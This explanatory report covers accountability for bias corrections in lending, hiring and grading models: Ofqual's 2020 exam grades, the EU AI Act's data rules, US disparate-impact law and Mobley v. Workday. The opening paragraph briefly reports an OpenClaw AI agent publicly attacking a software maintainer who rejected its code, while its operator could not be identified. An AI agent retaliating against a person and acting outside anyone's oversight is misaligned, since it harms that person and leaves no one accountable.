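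Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. In *No One to Blame*, they draw on earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to argue that some arrangements leave nobody who could answer for a decision, however hard people try. Their main example is the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. An OpenClaw agent publicly attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running it. A lender or a hospital is easier to deal with because a court or regulator knows whom to summon, but it is still difficult to get an explanation that covers the correction.

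### What each correction leaves behind

The table gives the usual position at a lender.

| What changes | Who makes the change | Record it leaves | Who may avoid answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Clerks or data engineers | Amended files, or weights stored with the training code | Staff who made the original errors |
| Algorithm | Engineers | Code and training settings | Managers who wanted the result |
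| Target | Managers and modellers | A definition of the outcome | Whoever kept poor records of the better outcome |
| Variables | Modellers | A list of inputs and their weights | People responsible for the conditions behind a proxy |
| Decision | Managers | A threshold or a written policy | Whoever built the model |

An applicant can detect some data corrections but not others. If a clerk removes a false default from her file, she can see the change and dispute it if it is wrong. But if an engineer reweights the records, every file stays the same, and she has no way of knowing that the lender counted each default in her group as 0.76 of a record. Even the organisation can lose track of how it handled the data, as Amsterdam did when it couldn't recreate its split between training and test records. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how poor record-keeping among AI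 suppliers produces a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

A constraint on training is even harder to contest. It may be a single line of code, but it can alter every weight in the model, so nobody can tell which part of a score came from it. To learn whether she was denied a loan because of the constraint, an applicant would need her score from a model trained without it, and the lender may not have kept such a model. Managers can then present a choice about who should get loans as a technical setting.

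A target is easier to argue about, because people who know no statistics can understand "repaid within three years". But they can object only if they know what the target is. Patients whom a hospital ranked by predicted cost had no obvious way to learn that cost was being used as a proxy for illness. After researchers discovered this, the hospital could say that it had bought the product in good faith, and the manufacturer could say that the product predicted costs accurately.

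Publishing a model's variables can make it much easier to challenge. Doctors could object to the race term in the 2009 kidney equation because the term was published. But a list of variables can also mislead. A lender that leaves out race may look neutral when home ownership partly stands in for race in its model.

Thresholds are the easiest correction for an applicant to contest, provided she can see them. If she scored 0.58 and the lender requires 0.60, she can ask who chose that number. However, a dispute about the threshold may distract from a fault in the score, and the model's maker can say that it only supplied information.

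A forum with real power can also affect how well a correction works. Meta's correction seemed to work better for housing advertisements, for which a court had set targets, than for job and credit advertisements.

### Whether a correction should be visible

Some people favour explicit targets and thresholds because these expose a value judgement that changes to the data or training would conceal. Suppose the lender wants to approve more people in group B. If it sets thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B, anyone who sees them can ask what justifies the difference. It could instead reweight its records until a single threshold of 0.60 produces similar approval rates. It would still be choosing to favour some applicants over others, but its policy would look the same for everyone, and it might never have to defend that choice.

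This contrast depends on what the lender publishes, since it could announce its weights or hide its thresholds in a settings file. Still, an applicant can work out from a published threshold what will happen to her, which she can't do from a published weight of 0.76.

Defenders of less visible corrections reply that openness can make a fair correction impossible to keep. Under separate thresholds, a man in group A who scores 0.64 and is denied a loan knows which rule led to his refusal. He can complain to a newspaper or sue, and the law may treat the visible rule more harshly than reweighting. A lender that expects this may go back to its old model. Group B then loses out, although the old model also rested on value judgements that nobody had been asked to defend.

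That is a serious objection to demanding full publicity only from organisations that try to correct their models, but a weaker defence of secrecy, because the people a hidden correction is meant to help can't check that it does. Amsterdam's reweighted model turned out to be biased in the opposite direction, and a city that had never measured or disclosed its results could have kept using it. A lender could compromise by explaining its correction in full to a regulator, though applicants would then have to trust the regulator to ask the right questions.

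### Responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain

Accountability also depends on whether the people who build models think it is their job to answer these questions. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

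Developers of general tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to the maker of a machine that makes pipe, who can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. Another had built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the components, because other people had written them, and he didn't think it was his job to look for bias in the translations. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus thought he was describing how he saw the work divided, rather than making excuses.

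Developers closer to the customer could see more of the possible harms, but some developers were glad not to see them. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for military clients said that programme managers acted as a buffer between him and the users. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know how the X-ray machine worked, so he couldn't judge the limitations of his images. Someone in his position could reweight the data but would struggle to say which records were wrong.

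Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. Growth makes it worse, because a company that has met all its customers can't meet them all once it has 10,000.

Some developers did act on their concerns. A client asked one team to track the movements of garment workers, and an engineer who watched the videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. The delay may have protected the workers, but it depended on one engineer having watched the videos, and nobody had to justify the project to the workers.

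The interviewees did pay attention to bias in a narrow, measurable sense. Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to well-known failures such as those in *Gender Shades*, and partly to teams being able to treat bias as a separate task. One military researcher worried about measurable bias in weapons but less about whom his customers would choose to aim them at. Treating bias this way favours repairs to the data or the training over questions about what the model should predict or how it is used. The interviews can't show how common this is, since the sample was small and included only one woman.

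A deployer may also be unable to answer for what its suppliers did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier may keep a risk secret, may not know about it, or may have built a component that causes trouble only when combined with others. The paper proposes that the deployer remain primarily responsible, but that regulators also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. A lender that rented a language model would then answer for what it asked the model and how it used the reply, while the provider would answer for a fault in the model that the lender could not have found.

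### Where practitioners make corrections

Public code gives some idea of where developers intervene. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 repositories that used at least one of 13 software libraries for measuring or correcting bias. About two thirds used them on the data, 63% before training the model and 43% after evaluating it. These figures include measurement as well as correction, and they overlap because most projects used the libraries at several stages.

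They are also a poor guide to what organisations do, since about 71% of the repositories were tutorials or explorations. Das and colleagues give one project as an example of work on data, but it had used its library only to convert a file, and they concede that this had no effect on fairness.

The other 60 repositories dealt with real problems, such as credit approval. Of the corrections in these projects, 44.8% changed the training, 37.9% the data and 17.2% the outputs. Developers therefore made most of their corrections where an affected person would have the most trouble finding them. None of the projects measured fairness to individuals or small subgroups, so their figures would not help much in answering one person's complaint. But the survey would miss a manager who changed a threshold in a policy document, or a hospital that chose a better target without using any of these libraries.

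*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that most attention went to correcting outputs, with less to early stages or the causes of bias. Most of the methods were far from ready for industrial use. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found that only 32% of 62 open-source fairness tools were still actively maintained. A lender that relied on an unmaintained tool might have nobody to ask why the tool had changed a prediction.

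### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government faced these problems in public when it had to award grades to pupils who had not sat their exams. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Five days later he told Parliament that the distribution of grades should be similar to that of other years. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to work out how to achieve this.

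Teachers sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why it didn't simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level results at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and some schools had been more optimistic than others.

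According to the Economics Observatory, Ofqual's program started from the grades that a school's earlier pupils had achieved in the subject, usually over three years. It adjusted these grades for differences in earlier exam results between those pupils and the 2020 group, then assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. *A-Levels 2020*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, quotes an illustration by the analyst Dennis Sherwood in which the program allocates four A*s to a school with 53 geography pupils. The pupil ranked fifth would miss an A* even if her teacher had predicted one.

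The magazine Significance pointed out that the program involved no machine learning, because people had written every step. But it predicted outcomes from past cases, as a learned model does.

Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result. But teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their exam marks. This made close agreement inevitable, according to an article published by the British Educational Research Association. Duong's *How bad were Ofqual's grades* puts the chance that a 2020 grade was wrong at 25% to 50%, even on Ofqual's own estimates. Ordinary exam grades are uncertain too. An English Language grade in 2018 had only a 61% chance of being right.

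The results came out on 13 August. *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35.6% were one grade below the teacher's prediction, 3.3% two below and 0.2% three below. Some pupils lost university places that depended on their grades. The method was hardest on strong pupils at schools where earlier pupils had done badly. For groups of fewer than 15, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades, which helped fee-paying schools because they have more small classes.

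Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) confirms that the regulators' analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups of pupils. But the regulators treated the existing gaps as acceptable and compared only averages. They could not use these analyses to answer a complaint from a pupil who might have been the first at her school to get an A*.

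She would also have struggled to contest her grade. The regulators didn't publish the full method in advance, partly because they didn't want to worry pupils or influence the teachers' grades. Ofqual's technical report, which came out with the results, ran to 319 pages. Staff had barely checked individual results and expected appeals to catch mistakes. The Week's *Exam U-turn* reported that Ofqual then suddenly withdrew its criteria for appeals.

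The prime minister, Boris Johnson, at first called the results "robust" and "dependable for employers". On 17 August the government stopped relying on the calculated grades alone and gave each pupil the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's. This helped many pupils, but it brought back the differences between schools that Ofqual had tried to remove, and pupils with cautious teachers gained less than those with optimistic ones.

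Later that month Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire, "I'm afraid your grades were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm," The London Economic reported. This is a clear case of blaming the computer, because the program had done what people designed it to do. Williamson had asked for grades in line with earlier years, and Ofqual had chosen to do this by tying pupils' grades to their school's past results.

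Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, and Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, both resigned. Williamson denied forcing Collier out and said he had not known the scale of the problem. Ofqual's chair told MPs that it had been a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would ever accept the method. FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco* also quotes a statement from the hearing that "the blame lies with us collectively", which doesn't identify who should answer for which choice. Heaton and colleagues analysed 18,239 tweets and found people blaming the algorithm, the government and Ofqual, often in phrases that hid who had done what.

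The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that the backlash would discourage public bodies from using models at all. In January 2021 Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". This gives some support to the fear that being open about a defensible method will lead to its abandonment, although here the regulators had withheld the details and then faced the anger all at once.

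The Office recommended a clear division between the person who commissions a model, usually a minister, and the officials who develop it. Under that division, in England, Williamson would have answered for requiring grades to match earlier years, and Ofqual for using each school's history to meet that requirement.

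## How the law treats each point of correction

Courts and regulators will judge a lender's correction under laws that were mostly written before anyone was correcting learned models. The law can treat two corrections differently even if they lead to nearly the same approvals, because a statute may forbid a lender to use race in loan decisions but not restrict how the lender trains its model. The EU requires the builders of certain systems to look for bias in their data, while American law mostly concerns whether the resulting decisions discriminate.

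### Europe's duty to examine the data

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

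Under Article 10, a lender that built its own model would have to look for false defaults in its files. The article also covers a provider's assumptions about what its data measure. A provider that used cost as a stand-in for illness would have to address that assumption, so the article covers some choices of target as well as the records.

Providers don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the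 market by the first of these dates need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

This exemption could discourage corrections. If a company retrained an old credit model on a better target in 2028, the change might bring the whole system under the new duties, while a competitor that did not correct the same fault would stay exempt. Moving a threshold seems less likely to count as a substantial modification, but no court has decided the question.

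### Using sensitive data to correct bias

To correct a bias between ethnic groups, an organisation usually has to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law generally forbids it from processing this information. The restricted categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too, and that harmful bias also occurs outside the high-risk category, for example in tools that score permit applications.

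The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It documents access and restricts it to authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
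- It does not let any other party receive or see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a allows the newly covered organisations to look for bias but doesn't require them to. A deployer, for example, may now check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group.

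Some of the conditions will cause problems in practice. Amsterdam's model looked balanced on past applications but became biased on live ones. A city that deleted its ethnic data once it had corrected a model for bias could not repeat the test on the same people later, though it might argue that the correction was not finished. The ban on sharing also causes trouble when one company builds the model and another uses it. A bank could find an ethnic disparity among its customers but could not send their ethnic data to the provider, who may be the only one able to retrain the model.

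### Whether European law prefers corrections to the data

Article 10 requires "appropriate measures" to mitigate bias but does not list them. A provider could therefore plausibly respond to a bias in its data by constraining the training, although the article's heading, data governance, might suggest correcting the data first. Other articles cover accuracy, human oversight and the risk that a system which keeps learning will learn from its own biased outputs.

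Article 4a has a clearer practical effect, because its conditions suit corrections that need sensitive data only for a limited time. A lender that reweights its records or constrains its training needs to know which groups past applicants belong to, but it can delete that information afterwards. A lender that uses separate thresholds needs to know every new applicant's group for as long as the thresholds are in use. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete, and the lender would also have to argue that deciding someone's application was part of "correcting" bias.

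EU equality law is another reason to avoid separate thresholds. A lender that approves or refuses people partly because of their ethnicity risks direct discrimination, which the law permits only in narrow circumstances, such as some forms of positive action. A neutral rule that disadvantages one group is indirect discrimination, which an organisation can defend by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU is strict about some variables even when they predict well. In 2011 its Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums because their risks differed.

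### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intention. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when it ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. The employer had not shown that either requirement was relevant to the jobs.

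Suppose the lender's groups are races. Under its first rule, group B's approval rate (37.5%) was 71% of group A's (52.5%). By a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. In a disparate-impact case, a refused applicant would first show the gap and the practice that caused it. The lender would then have to show that its rule served a legitimate business need, which it probably could if the scores predicted repayment. The applicant could still win by showing that another rule would meet that need with less effect on group B.

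If the lender instead sets separate thresholds, a man in group A whom it refuses may be able to show that he would have received a loan had he belonged to the other group. He can bring a disparate treatment claim without statistics. Congress expressly prohibited this kind of correction in hiring in 1991, barring employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

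Lawyers usually regard the other corrections as safer, though to different degrees.

| Correction | Whose race the lender needs to know | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting false defaults | Past applicants, and only to measure the effect | Low |
| Predicting a better outcome | Past applicants, and only to measure the effect | Low |
| Reweighing records or constraining training | Past applicants | Disputed |
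| Fitting with race and predicting without it | Past applicants | Disputed |
| Separate thresholds | Every new applicant | High |

A model that doesn't take race as an input will give the same score to any two people with identical files, even if the lender used race in training it. The timing of a correction also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider race while designing a test, to give everyone a fair opportunity. Changing a model before it scores anyone is more like designing the exam than discarding the results.

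Legal scholars disagree about how much protection this gives. Jason Bent treats race-aware training as a kind of affirmative action. He thinks the law can allow it, but that an organisation would have to justify it. Pauline Kim argues that many such corrections are not disparate treatment, since a developer has to choose among many possible models and nobody is entitled to the first one it builds. Yang and Dobbie, who tested Pope and Sydnor's method on New York defendants, also challenge the view that any use of race in an algorithm is unconstitutional.

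A critic can answer that the legally safer corrections may have the same purpose as the risky one. Reweighting the training data can produce much the same approvals as separate thresholds, so an applicant in group A who lost a loan because of reweighting might reasonably ask why it should matter whether the correction came before or after training.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

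The last stage of a disparate-impact case matters a great deal to developers, because many models can be equally accurate but differ in their disparities. Under the old federal lending rules, the test was whether a lender could reasonably meet its business need "as well by means that are less disparate in their impact".

A model that approved 47.5% of each group and made as many errors as the lender's first rule would look like a less discriminatory alternative, but the two are not equally profitable. If the lender earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £1,500 on each default, the first rule earns £232,500 and the alternative £230,000. A court would have to decide whether a model that earns 1.1% less meets the lender's need "as well".

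An applicant who wants to prove that a less discriminatory model exists doesn't have the lender's records or code. Emily Black, Pauline Kim and others have therefore argued that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for such models before using one. In a proper search, a developer would define its business need before seeing any results, then train models with different variables, targets and settings. It would measure each model's accuracy and disparity on records not used in training, and document why it rejected the fairer ones. Developers can object that the search has no natural end, since the next hundred models might always include a better one.

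The search also requires information about race, which American lenders generally may not ask for outside mortgage lending. They usually have to estimate it from names and addresses, which introduces the kinds of error that affected estimates of racial gaps in tax audits. American law has therefore given lenders a reason to make the check while restricting the data they need for it. European law now permits many organisations to collect such data but does not require them to make the check.

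### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The order's stated reason was that a company facing liability for unequal results will balance its decisions by race to protect itself, and so discriminate. Defenders of disparate impact reply that intent is hard to prove, that a needless barrier harms people whether or not anyone meant it to, and that a company with a good reason for its rule already has a defence.

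The order could not remove disparate impact from employment law, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. In lending, disparate impact depended more on regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had recorded that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply. The CFPB reversed this in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026.

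The bureau argued that the old regulation did not match the wording of the Act. It also noted that the Supreme Court has not found disparate impact in every anti-discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The industry argues, in America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, that the change will reduce uncertainty that could discourage innovative and inclusive lending. But most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

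The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, gives the fullest reply in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that courts and regulators had accepted disparate impact claims in lending for 50 years, that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs*, and that the phrase "on the basis of" supports such claims.

The new rule may also make some corrections riskier. A neutral criterion still counts as disparate treatment if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. If the lender drops home ownership from its model to approve more people in group B, someone could claim that it designed the new model to advantage them. Correcting a false default would be much easier to defend, because the lender has a reason to want accurate records whatever the effect on either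 group. A search for a less discriminatory model is harder to classify, since the lender would be using race to choose between models it otherwise considered equally good.

The rule also removes a legal way to use something like separate thresholds. Special purpose credit programmes let a lender offer credit to a class of people who probably would not qualify by its usual standards, but for-profit lenders may no longer define that class by race, colour, national origin or sex.

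The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations brought a second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

NCLC points out that even if the rule survives, a borrower can ask a court to reject the bureau's interpretation. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mortgage applicants have a more secure claim because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but they may have to pursue it without much federal help. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, and Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate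 impact* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stopped enforcing such claims.

### Whether a corrected prediction is a false one

A further executive order, in December 2025, objected to correction itself. It claimed that Colorado's AI law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

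The argument has some force when a score is accurate. If 58% of the people in group B who score 0.58 repay, a lender that reports their chance of repayment as 0.65 is reporting a false figure. Mayson objected to adjusting risk scores for similar reasons. But few of the disputed corrections replace an accurate score with a false one. When a lender removes a false default from its files, its predictions become more accurate. A hospital that predicts illness instead of cost makes a different prediction, which may be just as accurate, and a lender that changes its threshold does not change the score. A regulator who assumed that the original output was true would also have no way to deal with faulty labels.

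Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, but did not prescribe any particular correction. Its supporters thought people harmed by a model should not have to prove intent, while many companies objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". The state postponed the law until June 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, so it does more to help people question decisions than to make developers look for bias.

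### What the states still enforce

Other states continue to use disparate impact. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that its model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The complaint concerned a choice of variable, so Earnest could not have answered it by showing that the model did not use race.

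The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A national lender that stopped testing for disparate impact because of the federal changes would still risk liability in these states. It would also have to reconcile state requirements with federal suspicion of criteria chosen to help a particular group.

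### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits don't depend on federal enforcement, and one may determine whether a company that sells a model is liable for its customers' decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled. Others later joined him and added claims of sex discrimination.

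Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court agreed that Workday was not an "employment agency", since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

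In 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken the same view. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the claim continue.

Her ruling of 22 June went further on the vendor's responsibility. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so Workday can be liable even if its customers are not. The law can also cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Lin also let a claim under federal disability law proceed. It alleges that the software treats signs such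 as gaps in employment as proxies for illness. If it does, removing health information from the inputs would not have been enough to prevent the discrimination.

In the latest reported ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim because an appeal would not end the case sooner, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). The parties were still gathering evidence, and the court had not decided whether the software discriminated. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thinks commentators exaggerated the March order, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true. In a statement quoted in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026), Workday calls the claims false and says that its technology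 considers only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously.

The plaintiffs won't easily find out what those tests showed. On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were for legal advice, not business use. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

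The ruling could make companies less willing to correct their models. If a company gave its test results to engineers to retrain a biased model, it would be using the results for business and might find it harder to keep them secret. California's employment regulations create the opposite incentive. Since October 2025, they have made evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims and defences. An employer or vendor that wants credit for its tests may therefore have to disclose the disparities it found and how it responded.
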